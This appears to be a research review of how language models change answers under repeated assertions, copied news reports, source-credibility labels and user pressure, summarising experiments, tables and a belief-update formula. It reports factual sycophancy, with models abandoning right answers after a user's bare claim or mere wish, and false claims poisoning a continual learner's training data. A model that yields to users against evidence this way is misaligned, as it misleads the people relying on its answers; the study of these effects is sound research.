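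When models changed a right answer to a wrong one, they usually did so with high confidence. The average probability of the wrong option they were pushed towards rose from about 6% to about 85%. Under Bayes' rule, justifying that rise would require a likelihood ratio of roughly 90, although this estimate uses averages and leaves out the cases where the model kept its answer. In the previous section's example, a user's assertion had a ratio of 3 and repeating it had a ratio close to 1. The models' explanations rarely showed why their answers had changed. In 95% of harmful revisions with no speaker, the model justified its new answer by the content of the question.

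Correct assertions also changed the models' answers. When the six lines gave the right answer without attributing it to a speaker, the models corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers, compared with 7.6% after a request to double-check. A model trained to ignore all such lines would lose these corrections.

Persuasion also can't explain some of the changes in the experiment. When the model had already given the right answer and the lines asserted that same answer, it still switched to a wrong one 25.7% of the time, more often than when it was only asked to double-check. When three lines asserted the right answer and three asserted a wrong one, 44.3% of right answers changed. Some of the 66.5% may therefore come from general instability when text about the answer appears, rather than from movement towards the claim.

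Hu and Qu suggest that models treat the inserted text as evidence and weigh it by its apparent source. To test this, they put a short label in front of the same six lines, using two of the models and two of the datasets. Without a label, the lines changed 97.0% of right answers. They changed between 85% and 99% when attributed to a person, a database, an expert or a retrieved reference, and 52.0% when described as an unrelated random string. The label therefore matters, but even the lines described as unrelated changed far more right answers than a plain request to double-check, which changed 7.5% with the same models and datasets.

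Even in a condition with no named speaker, a model could treat the lines as a hint from whoever is asking, because they arrive when the question is asked again. Hu and Qu's definition allows for this, since it only requires that the text name no source.

### One line repeated, or several speakers

The floor experiment always used six lines, so it can't show whether six lines have more effect than one. To test this, Hu and Qu varied the number of lines, again with two models and two datasets. One version repeated the same unattributed line, and the other attributed each line to a different named speaker.

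| Harmful revision with | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same line repeated | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| A different speaker for each line | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

A single unattributed line had the largest effect on the models' answers, and repeating it reduced that effect, so the repetition itself didn't persuade them. Hu and Qu suspect that the models treat a single line as a brief hint but a block of identical lines as something more like interference.

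Adding speakers initially raised harmful revision from 51.3% to 68.6%, but the rate fell back at six speakers. Six speakers were also less persuasive than a single unattributed line. The number of agreeing speakers therefore poorly explains why the model changed its answers. These results don't show whether models discount copied reports once they know where each one came from.

The first user to say that Australia's capital is Sydney would influence an assistant built on such a model more than the next five would. If the assistant gives way to a single assertion, it has a problem even without repetition.

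### Newer and larger models

Other studies show much weaker effects in some models. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, had four models act as social media users and respond to five news feeds of four tweets each, with one tweet appearing in every feed. Each model then rated that tweet's claim and three new ones for truth, importance, interest or sentiment on a seven-point scale. Repeating this with 100 statements and many different feeds gave 336,000 ratings.

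Each of the four models responded differently to repetition. Gemma-3-4B rated repeated claims 0.98 points truer than new ones, and its truth ratings rose more than any others, as the illusory truth effect predicts. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated claims 1.01 points truer but 1.18 points more important, which the team classed as mere exposure, a general preference for the familiar. Llama-3.1-8B rated them 0.10 points truer but less important, interesting and cheerful. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly, but it rated repeated claims 0.26 points less interesting, which the team tentatively described as mild scepticism.

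In Gemma, repetition raised truth ratings most for doubtful claims. The team's fitted line predicts a gain of about 1.6 points for a claim rated 2 for truth when new, but only about 0.1 for one rated 6. Differences between feeds and differences between claims each accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, while repetition, the choice of model and the type of rating together accounted for 6.4%. The rated claims had appeared either five times or not at all, so the study, like the floor experiment, measures the effect of exposure but not what the later copies added.

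Most studies of majority pressure adapt an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Asch asked people to match the length of a line after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors roughly a third of the time. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) ran an early version for models in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, in which six other agents gave a wrong answer to a reasoning problem. GPT-4o abandoned 24.4% of its right answers. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 abandoned 95.3%, and the 72-billion-parameter version abandoned 28.9%.

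Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that 12 open-weight models adopted the wrong answer of seven unanimous peers only 13.3% of the time on average, and 6.7% when they reasoned before answering. Conformity fell to 4.2% when the prompt assigned the model to a "blue" group and its peers to a "green" one, although the colors had no bearing on who was right. These rates are far below the 57.4% that Hu and Qu measured with numbered people, even though some of the models in the two studies are similar in size. One reason may be that Soffer and colleagues count only switches to the majority's answer, while Hu and Qu count any change from right to wrong. Hu and Qu also show the model its first answer and ask it to answer again, which may encourage it to revise.

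In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six of the most capable public models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). They asked each model to fill a blank in a sentence 100 times to measure how often it used each word on its own. Each model then chose between words in a multiple-choice question, first alone and then after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

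With ten participants, models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often if they had regularly used it on their own. If they had never used it, the increase was 30 points for a word close in meaning to their favorite, 24 for one moderately close, and zero for one with a very different meaning. The effect mostly grew until there were five participants, then levelled off. For words the models already used, the increase ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

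So newer models still move towards other people's answers, but mainly when those answers were already plausible to them. The task had no factual answer, so a model that switched between two suitable adjectives hadn't abandoned a correct one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model that reliably names Canberra as Australia's capital would treat Sydney like one of the distant words. It also had no condition in which the word was repeated without a speaker, so some or all of the 49 points could come from seeing the word again and not from the people who chose it.

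The 66.5% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to current assistants. Nobody has run the speaker-free test on the largest models, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings show that repeated exposure doesn't always raise belief. Larger models aren't reliably more resistant, either. The larger Qwen2 model was more independent in Weng and colleagues' tests, but among Hu and Qu's three Qwen2.5 models the floor rose with size, from 62.1% to 91.8%. Tests of any model still need the speaker-free control, because without it researchers can mistake the effect of a sentence for the effect of a crowd.

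### How evidence in a prompt adds up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for how a model's answers change as examples accumulate in its context window. They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, such as whether it should answer in its usual character or in a different one. Each example that fits the new character is evidence for it. For an ideal reasoner with independent examples, the log-odds would rise by the same amount each time. Earlier work found that models gain less from later examples, so the formula slows the growth:

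log-odds = b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the starting log-odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the effect of later examples shrinks. Converting the log-odds back to a probability gives an S-shaped curve that barely moves at first, rises quickly around even odds and then flattens out near 100%. The probability reaches even odds when N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

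Suppose this formula also described repeated assertions, and a false claim started at log-odds of −6, or about 1 in 400. With invented values of 1.5 for γ and 0.5 for α, the evidence would grow with the square root of the number of assertions.

| Assertions | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| 4 | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| 9 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 82% |
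| 36 | 3.0 | 95% |

A tester who stopped at four assertions would see a probability below 5% and might conclude that the model was safe. Between nine and 25 assertions, the model goes from probably rejecting the claim to probably accepting it. Doubling the initial doubt, to log-odds of −12, would raise the number of assertions needed to reach even odds from 16 to 64.

If all the assertions were blind copies of the first, the probability should stay at 1.1%. The formula slows the increase but doesn't stop it, because N^(1−α) keeps growing as long as α is below 1. A model that followed this curve would accept any claim that appeared often enough. The discount for dependent sources does have a limit, so a thousand users with a correlation of 0.2 can never count for more than five independent ones.

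Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, giving it up to 128 examples of questions answered in character, for instance as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data not used to fit it. The correlation was the same for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which needed fewer examples to switch. The team also shifted the starting log-odds directly by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, which moved the whole curve left or right, as the formula predicts.

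Each of those examples gave the model something new because it answered a different question, whereas repeating that the capital is Sydney adds nothing new. Hu and Qu's results for one repeated line don't fit the curve, since the effect was largest at one copy and then fell. The levelling-off after five participants in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's study fits diminishing returns but not a continued climb to 100%. Hassan and Barber's results in people are closer to the curve, since belief rose in shrinking increments. For now, the S-curve describes how models learn from examples, and applying it to repeated falsehoods is a hypothesis.

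### Weighing hypotheses or copying text

A good fit doesn't show that the model is weighing anything, because copying might produce a similar curve. Language models contain induction circuits, which find an earlier passage that matches the current one and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If the context window contains "the capital of Australia is Sydney", such a circuit makes "Sydney" more likely the next time the sentence begins, whether or not the statement is true. This effect can build up as matching passages accumulate.

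Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate the two explanations in Llama-3.1-8B. They arranged 16 ordinary words in either a grid or a ring and produced text by stepping at random from one word to a neighbouring one. The model had to predict a valid next word. When the text mixed steps from both arrangements, the model needed more of it to learn the grid than the ring. The team takes this as a bias towards simpler hypotheses, which copying wouldn't produce. But the grid has 24 links and the ring has 16, so copying might also require more text to cover the grid's links.

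The model's internal activations are better evidence. When the text was split evenly between the grid and the ring, the activations represented both arrangements at once but separately, whereas the team expected copying to blend them. Transplanting activations from a grid text into a ring text also made the model favor grid neighbors, including pairs that never appeared in the ring text. That effect appeared only in the model's later layers, which suggests that copied word pairs still mattered. The team concludes that both mechanisms operate together, though it tested only one small model on an artificial task.

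Hu and Qu's results also point to a mixture. They take the weak effect of asserting a nonexistent option as a sign that models need a real answer to move towards. But they measured only the probabilities of the listed options, so their results would not show whether a model had copied the nonexistent letter. The random-string label is more informative because it reduced harmful revision from 97.0% to 52.0% while the six lines stayed the same. A circuit that only copied text should have had much the same effect with or without the label, so the models must have been using the label to some extent. If copying accounts for much of the remaining 52%, telling a model that a claim is worthless will only partly protect it.

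## Whether models can tell copies from independent reports

If a thousand users repeat a claim that they all took from one post, an assistant should give their reports little more weight than the post itself. To do that, it has to recognise that the reports share a source and then discount them, and models can fail at either step.

Part of the difficulty is that two reports can be alike in several ways. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, separate four properties:

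- similar wording, which software can measure
- derivation, where one report takes its information from another, however it is worded
- separate gathering, where each reporter finds out for themselves
- truth, which none of the others guarantees

Two users can both type "Sydney is the capital of Australia" without either having copied the other. If a chatbot rewords one user's post, the result is still a copy, even if it shares no phrases with the original. Ten people can also reach the same wrong answer separately if each looks at a map and assumes that the biggest city must be the capital.

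Reports can also be partly independent. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. A different newspaper that relied on the same news agency would give him slightly more evidence than the second copy, but less than a newspaper with its own reporter.

People often miss these differences too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes correlation neglect, in which someone mistakes agreement between sources for independent corroboration, and cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann (2019) among the evidence. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) found a related error, which they called the illusion of consensus. People in their study failed to distinguish a true consensus from a false one, in which many reports rest on a single source.

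### What makes a model accept a copied claim

Copying is common in the news. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 English articles from 2017–2019 closely matched an article from another outlet. The real share is probably higher, because they sampled only about 28% of the full collection. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 came from a news agency and 40 from papers with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages.

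The team then asked four models to judge whether claims were true or false. Eighty of the claims were false statements about invented people, so the judges had little evidence except the reports in the prompt. The table gives the share of these false claims that each judge accepted. The judges accepted true statements about invented people at nearly the same rates, and almost never accepted a false one without a report.

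| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
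| Three copies, with a table showing the shared source | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4, two small models the team ran locally, treated copies as confirmation. Llama did so only when the copies came from different outlets, while phi4 responded to both the repetition and the variety of outlets. A note that all the reports reprinted one story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report, so copies could do little to increase its acceptance.

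Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest judge, was more discerning, and its rise from 64% to 76% could be chance. But it accepted every claim when three outlets worded it differently. Different wording doesn't show that anyone checked the claim separately. Bara points out that language models can now turn one source into many differently worded reports at almost no cost.

The note about a shared source cut Gemini Pro's acceptance to zero, which is too low. Three copies of one report are about as much evidence as one copy, and one copy persuaded the model 64% of the time. With the note, it also accepted none of the true claims. Forcing a yes-or-no answer explains some of this. When the team also allowed "unsure", Gemini Pro chose it for 89% of the false claims with one report and for all of them with the note.

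Gemini Pro also responded more to notes that lowered confidence than to notes that raised it. Three differently worded reports persuaded it 100% of the time, but only 36% of the time when a note described them as rewrites of one story. A false note that three identical copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any judge. This makes Gemini Pro harder to persuade of a false claim, but easier to dissuade from a true one.

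The two small judges accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, though some of phi4's drop came from answers that ran past the length limit. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, likewise found that most models discount exact repetitions much more than the effect of a single message would predict. They interpret this as sensitivity to some forms of source dependence. That explanation is hard to accept for Llama and phi4, which ignored an explicit statement that the reports shared a source. Their acceptance may have dropped simply because ten identical paragraphs look odd.

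Trained knowledge gave the judges some protection. Three copies raised acceptance of false claims about familiar facts from 6% to 16% in Gemini Pro and from 7% to 24% in phi4. But they also raised acceptance of legitimate updates to familiar facts, from 6% to 11% in Gemini Pro and from 5% to 20% in phi4. The copies made the judges more likely to accept both kinds of claim, and didn't help them tell a legitimate update, such as Maduro's capture, from a falsehood, such as Sydney being the capital.

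### Showing the model one report from each source

If a model ignores notes about copying, a developer can remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tested this with a simulated continual learner, a small model that keeps training on incoming reports. It received reports of 500 true claims and 171 false ones over 30 simulated days. In the main test, each false claim arrived once and then in ten copies. A judge read the reports received so far and decided whether the learner should train on the claim.

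The filter grouped reports into chains of copies and showed the judge only the earliest report from each chain.

| Judge | False claims accepted, all reports | False claims accepted, one per chain | True claims accepted, all reports | True claims accepted, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
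| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

The filter helped every judge and lowered acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 percentage points. It helped Gemini Flash least, because removing copies doesn't help a judge that accepts a claim after a single report.

Counting sources worked badly. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports accepted every copied falsehood and only a quarter of the truths. Requiring two separate sources still let in 57% of the falsehoods, because the software recognised only 92% of lightly edited copies and counted any it missed as a second source. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. The rule also rejected the half of the true claims that had only one source.

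Whether a falsehood entered the training data at all mattered most. With no filter or judge, the learner absorbed 86% of the false claims about invented people when it trained on every copy, and 83% when it trained on each claim once.

The original software matched none of the articles that three language models had rewritten. The team therefore added a test that measures how many of the names, numbers and quotations in a later report are missing from the earlier one. A rewrite adds few of these, while a journalist who investigates separately usually adds several. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles that human journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists tend to add details of their own.

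In a more realistic test, the team inserted the claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors on them. With phi4 as judge, the filter cut acceptance of false claims from 57% to 9% for plain copies, from 67% to 14% for rewrites, and from 67% to 34% for rewrites with invented details. The result for plain copies overstates the filter's performance, because the same software had been used to select those chains. The filter also lowered acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama. The drop was larger for Llama because repetition had also been raising its acceptance of true claims.

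The filter failed when two outlets colluded on a false story without copying each other. phi4 accepted 62% of these stories without the filter and 61% with it. The rule requiring two chains accepted 99%. Users who organised to make the same false claim, each in their own way, would pose the same problem for an assistant. Metales and colleagues suggest looking for evidence outside the text, such as who owns the outlets and when they published.

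### When repetition outweighs credibility

Models give more weight to more trustworthy sources until a less trusted source repeats itself. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or thing, such as a person's nationality. The team measured how much naming a source for each table changed the probabilities of the models' answers. Overall, the models favoured government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users.

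The researchers then set one government source against social media users and strengthened the social media side in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference, in points |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two users | 33.9 |
| Two copies of the table, from the same user | 30.0 |
| One copy of the table, from two users | 6.2 |

With two copies of the table, all 13 models preferred the social media claim, even when the same user had supplied both. With one copy from two users, they still preferred the government's. This is backwards, because a second copy from the same user can't add evidence the way a second user might. It also fits the speaker-free baseline in the previous section, where unattributed lines changed most right answers.

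Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one small model, Gemma-3-4B. They kept a frozen copy as the teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to minimise

0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition),

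where D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The larger term penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice, and the smaller one helps it keep the teacher's preferences.

The training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used governments and social media users. With a prompt about credibility added, the effect of repeating an unattributed claim against a government source fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The effect of repeating a social media claim fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. But no training example included a further report that should change the answer, so this method can't teach a model which later reports contain something new.

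Language models can give a text more weight when it is split into several records, even if nothing is repeated. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small models 160 words from one source, either as a single record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text made the answer it supported 10 to 33 percentage points more likely. When the 160 words came from four different sources, merging them into one record made the answer 9 to 32 points less likely.

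Some of this effect probably came from the extra headers and labels around the additional records. In a stricter version where every prompt had the same six slots and the same length, splitting the text added only 0.6 to 13.3 points. In another test with fictional products, the effect reversed in some models. Mistral-7B, for example, became less likely to favour a source's answer when that source was split into four records. The size and direction of the effect therefore depend on the model and the material, but a search tool that cuts a web page into four excerpts may unintentionally give that page extra weight.

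Liu and colleagues also refine Bara's proof that messages alone don't generally reveal their sources. They show that a program can always recover the sources from the text if and only if different arrangements of sources can never produce the same text.

### Recognising a shared source but counting it twice

A model can recognise that two reports share a source and still count them as separate evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* using medical research, where one clinical trial often leads to several papers. A later paper may add useful detail about the trial, but it doesn't report a new one.

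One case was about the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model first received a report from a trial called STRIVE. In one task, it had to identify which of two further papers was independent of that report: a later analysis of STRIVE or a report from a separate trial called ARISE. In another task, it assessed the combined evidence from the first report and one further paper, without access to its earlier answer.

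GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, picked out the independent trial in all ten attempts. But when it assessed the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts. Two other cases, on asthma and kidney disease, gave identical results. Across nine cases, however, the model correctly treated exact repeats and empty updates as adding nothing in all 45 attempts.

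In two later cases, sorting the reports by trial and telling GPT-5.5 to combine evidence trial by trial reduced its mistakes from four in five attempts to none. It still counted the independent trial every time. The instruction didn't help Qwen3-4B or Gemma-3-4B, two much smaller models, which made the mistake in all five attempts both with and without it.

In the kidney disease case, a general rule about dependent studies was also enough to correct GPT-5.5. This suggests that the model could identify which papers shared a trial but didn't use that information until prompted. A less worrying possibility is that it took "independent corroboration" to mean any further paper that agrees, and the rule corrected that misunderstanding. The evidence is also limited because the whole study covers 14 selected medical claims, and running the same prompt five times measures a model's consistency rather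 than how often the problem occurs.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap between identifying a clue about evidence and using it. They gave three Qwen models a structured record of the evidence, then added a principle for weighing it. In the two larger models, adding the principle increased sensitivity to source reliability by 39 and 47 percentage points over the record alone. In the smallest model, it instead changed sensitivity to whether reports shared an origin.

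### When "count each source once" makes answers worse

Developers often tell a model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on the yes/no questions for which they had worked out exact answers. Each question had two sources with three reports each, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The dependence between one source's reports ranged from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (pure copies). Counting each source once is right when the reports are pure copies, but when their errors are independent it discards two useful reports from each source.

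If the fact starts at even odds and all six reports support it, the correct probability varies with how much the reports depend on each other, but someone who counts each source once always gets the same answer.

| Dependence between one source's reports | Correct probability | Probability when counting each source once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.6% | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| 0.6 | 82.9% | 77.5% |
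| 1 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 such problems. The prompt included all the information the models needed: how reliable and how dependent the reports were, and which source each came from. Without any added instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got almost every answer right to within a tenth of a percentage point. When told to count each source once, they followed the instruction just as precisely, but their answers got worse. When the reports' errors were independent, the models' average squared error rose from almost nothing to 0.044, equivalent to an error of about 21 percentage points. The increase was smaller when the reports were more dependent, and it disappeared when they were pure copies.

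Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave too much weight to agreeing reports. Even when the second and third reports from a source added nothing, it treated the three as worth about 2.9 independent reports. The instruction raised Haiku's squared error by 0.030 when the reports' errors were independent and lowered it by the same amount when they were fully dependent. It began to help somewhere between a dependence of 0.3 and 0.6.

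GPT-6 Luna had the opposite weakness and stayed too close to the starting probability. The instruction reduced its error from 0.079 to 0.065 when errors were independent, even though Luna followed it exactly in only 165 of 744 problems. A developer who checked only whether models followed the instruction would have ranked Opus and Sol first and Luna last, although the instruction helped Luna most and Opus and Sol least.

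A gentler note told the models that a copy adds nothing, while a different report from the same source adds an amount that depends on how the source produces its reports. This note was safer because it never made any of the four models noticeably worse, but it helped Haiku much less than the stricter instruction did when reports were fully dependent.

In a separate test, replacing a copy with a paraphrase barely changed Opus's and Sol's answers, while a new report changed them by exactly the right amount. These two models, among the strongest recent ones, can therefore discount dependent reports almost perfectly when told how the reports depend on each other. When the researchers described the dependence only in words and withheld some of the numbers, Opus matched the exact answer in only 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435, though both still responded to dependence in roughly the right way.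 An assistant usually has even less information about whether its users' reports are dependent.

### Training models to use provenance

Instructions have to suit the model, so another approach is to train the model to use provenance. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, which each have about four billion weights. Each training problem contained a yes/no question and a set of reports, each marked as a new observation or a relay of an earlier one. The prompt also included each source's record of right and wrong reports, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability.

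Ordinary training would show the model separate problems with the right answers. Huang and colleagues also trained it on how its answers to related problems should compare. Adding relays or reordering the reports should leave the answer unchanged. Adding a new observation should shift the log-odds by the correct amount, however many relays came before it.

After eight relays of existing evidence, the answer from the Qwen model with ordinary training had moved by about 1.01 in log-odds, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.75. With the additional training, it moved by only 0.09. Phi's drift fell from 1.11 to 0.12. Errors in how far new observations moved the answer also fell, by 41% in Qwen and 44% in Phi.

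A model could reduce drift by refusing to update on anything, so the researchers compared pairs of prompts that differed only in provenance. In each pair, the same author reported the same result, marked as a relay in one prompt and as a new measurement in the other. With ordinary training, the models responded to this difference at only 3% and 7% of the correct strength. The additional training raised this to 78% and 77%. Drift from relays and copies fell by a factor of roughly 15 to 40, while errors on single new observations stayed about the same, so the models were still responding to new evidence.

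Huang and colleagues also simulated a loop in which people repeated the model's confident answers back to it. The additional training reduced drift here too. Individual predictions got very slightly worse overall, mostly on problems with starting probabilities and source records unlike those in training. The additional training also used more versions of each problem than the ordinary training, which may account for some of the improvement.

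The main limit is that every prompt stated the provenance correctly. Users can be mistaken or lie about where they heard something, and Kawada and Kellis found that models weigh a message differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing confirms the claim. A model that has learned to trust provenance labels could therefore give a copied falsehood full weight if each user says they checked it themselves.

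## Giving in to users and learning from them

Keeping track of sources does little good if an assistant gives in to the first user who contradicts it. This factual sycophancy has two main explanations. The model may have learned to give answers users like, or it may give too much weight to a user's assertion as evidence. These explanations call for different fixes. Training the model to disagree more shouldn't remove any useful behavior if the problem is approval-seeking, but it could make the model ignore users who are right if the problem is that it overweights their assertions.

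### The case for each explanation

The best support for the approval explanation comes from preference tuning on people's ratings. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that both people and preference models, which stand in for human raters during training, give higher ratings to responses that affirm the user. A model trained on such ratings can score better by agreeing with a user who is wrong than by correcting them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad accept this evidence in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), although they argue for the other explanation. The approval explanation also accounts for flattery, such as praise for a poor poem, where the user has made no factual claim for the model to weigh.

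According to the evidence explanation, sycophancy is a side effect of a model's useful tendency to rely on information in its context window. An assistant has to revise its answers when that information includes news, corrections or search results, and it usually can't check each claim. It will therefore adopt users' mistakes along with their corrections, whether or not agreeing pleases anyone.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If models seek approval, a user's opinion should sway them more than an expert's, and the effect should fade when the user can't see the answer. If models give evidence too much weight, anyone who makes the claim should sway them, and reliable sources should sway them most.

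### Changing the source and the audience

Shapira and colleagues tested these predictions on four models from 2026: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They took hard multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects and kept those the model answered correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, found most plausible. The sentence came either with the question or as a challenge after the model had answered.

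The same false claim swayed the models no matter who made it, but experts, textbooks and agreeing independent sources swayed them far more often than the user did. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher past accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The user did have more influence than an unnamed third party, such as a friend the user had asked, but this could be explained by either giving in to the user or learning from them, since a friend's opinion is also second-hand.

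The result of a lookup tool was especially persuasive, but a user's report that a tool had returned the answer persuaded most of the models nearly as much. Similarly, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, by Kawada and Kellis, found that nine open-weight models adopted a wrong sum more often when a user said a calculator had shown it than when a user said they believed it. The median difference was 17.6 percentage points.

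Shapira and colleagues varied who would see the answer, to separate the user's effect as a source from the user's effect as an audience. They told the model in one version that the user would see the answer and might respond, and in the other that only an independent grader would see it. In both versions, they told the model that its score depended only on being correct. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in each. The researchers also confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer and used this information in a side task where it affected the best choice.

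This is good evidence that the models weren't tailoring their answers to an audience, but weaker evidence against a trained habit of agreeing, which would persist without one. The instruction in both versions that only correctness counted may also have hidden a difference that appears in ordinary chats.

One result in the study's appendix doesn't fit the evidence explanation well. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also faced users who expressed only a wish about the answer, for example by saying they would be pleased if a certain option were right. A wish isn't evidence, yet it made Llama abandon 57.7% of its right answers, about as many as when users stated a belief or a doubt (57.4%). Qwen abandoned 73.6% after a wish, compared with 51.3% after a belief or a doubt.

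These models may have been seeking approval or may have read the wish as an instruction. Llama could tell a wish from a claim when prompted to. After a system prompt told it to consider whether a user's claims were correct before agreeing, it gave in to only 4.3% of wishes but 21.8% of beliefs and doubts. Shapira and colleagues don't report the same test on the four larger models, so the evidence explanation is better supported for those than for the small ones.

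### Models that resist users also resist experts

A model can score well on a sycophancy test by refusing to ever change its answers. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the model had answered incorrectly, in which the user or a credible source suggested the right answer. These made up half of the comparison. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the suggestion.

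| Model | Suggested by the user | Suggested by a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A test that looked only at users would make Opus seem much the better model. But Opus hardly distinguished between the two kinds of source. A credible source multiplied the odds that it would adopt a suggestion by about 1.4, compared with about 14 for Sonnet. Opus may have good reason to trust its own answers, but on half of these questions its answer was wrong, and it still turned down nearly three-quarters of the suggestions from credible sources. Sonnet distinguished better, but started from far too much trust in bare assertions. (Because the figures pool right and wrong suggestions, 21% and 78% aren't rates of sycophancy.)

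The difference between models could simply reflect how firmly each one holds its answers, so the researchers also compared each model before and after trying to reduce its sycophancy. They used system prompts that warned only about the user's claims and, in the open models, also adjusted the activations. Afterward, the models adopted claims less often from both users and credible sources. The two drops correlated at 0.87 in the four larger models and 0.90 in the open ones.

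The prompt that helped Llama resist users' wishes also lowered its score on a broad test of academic knowledge from 57.0% to 35.9%, even though no user was making a claim in that test.

### Whether shared weights mean a shared function

If the same weights support sycophancy and useful updating, removing them should weaken both. Shapira and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by pruning weights, or setting them to zero. They collected 512 cases in which each model gave in to a user and estimated how much removing each weight would discourage those responses. Of each model's billions of weights, they protected those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then pruned the 1,000 with the highest estimates among the rest. None of the examples used to select weights contained an outside source or a correct suggestion.

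After pruning, Llama abandoned 37.5% of its right answers under user pressure, down from 57.4%, and Qwen abandoned 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Pruning 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference. Performance on unrelated tasks stayed close to normal, including on a test of learning the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt. But the pruned models also responded less to reliable sources, as measured by how far their log-odds moved towards the suggested answer.

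| Suggestion | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Right answer from the user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Wrong answer from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

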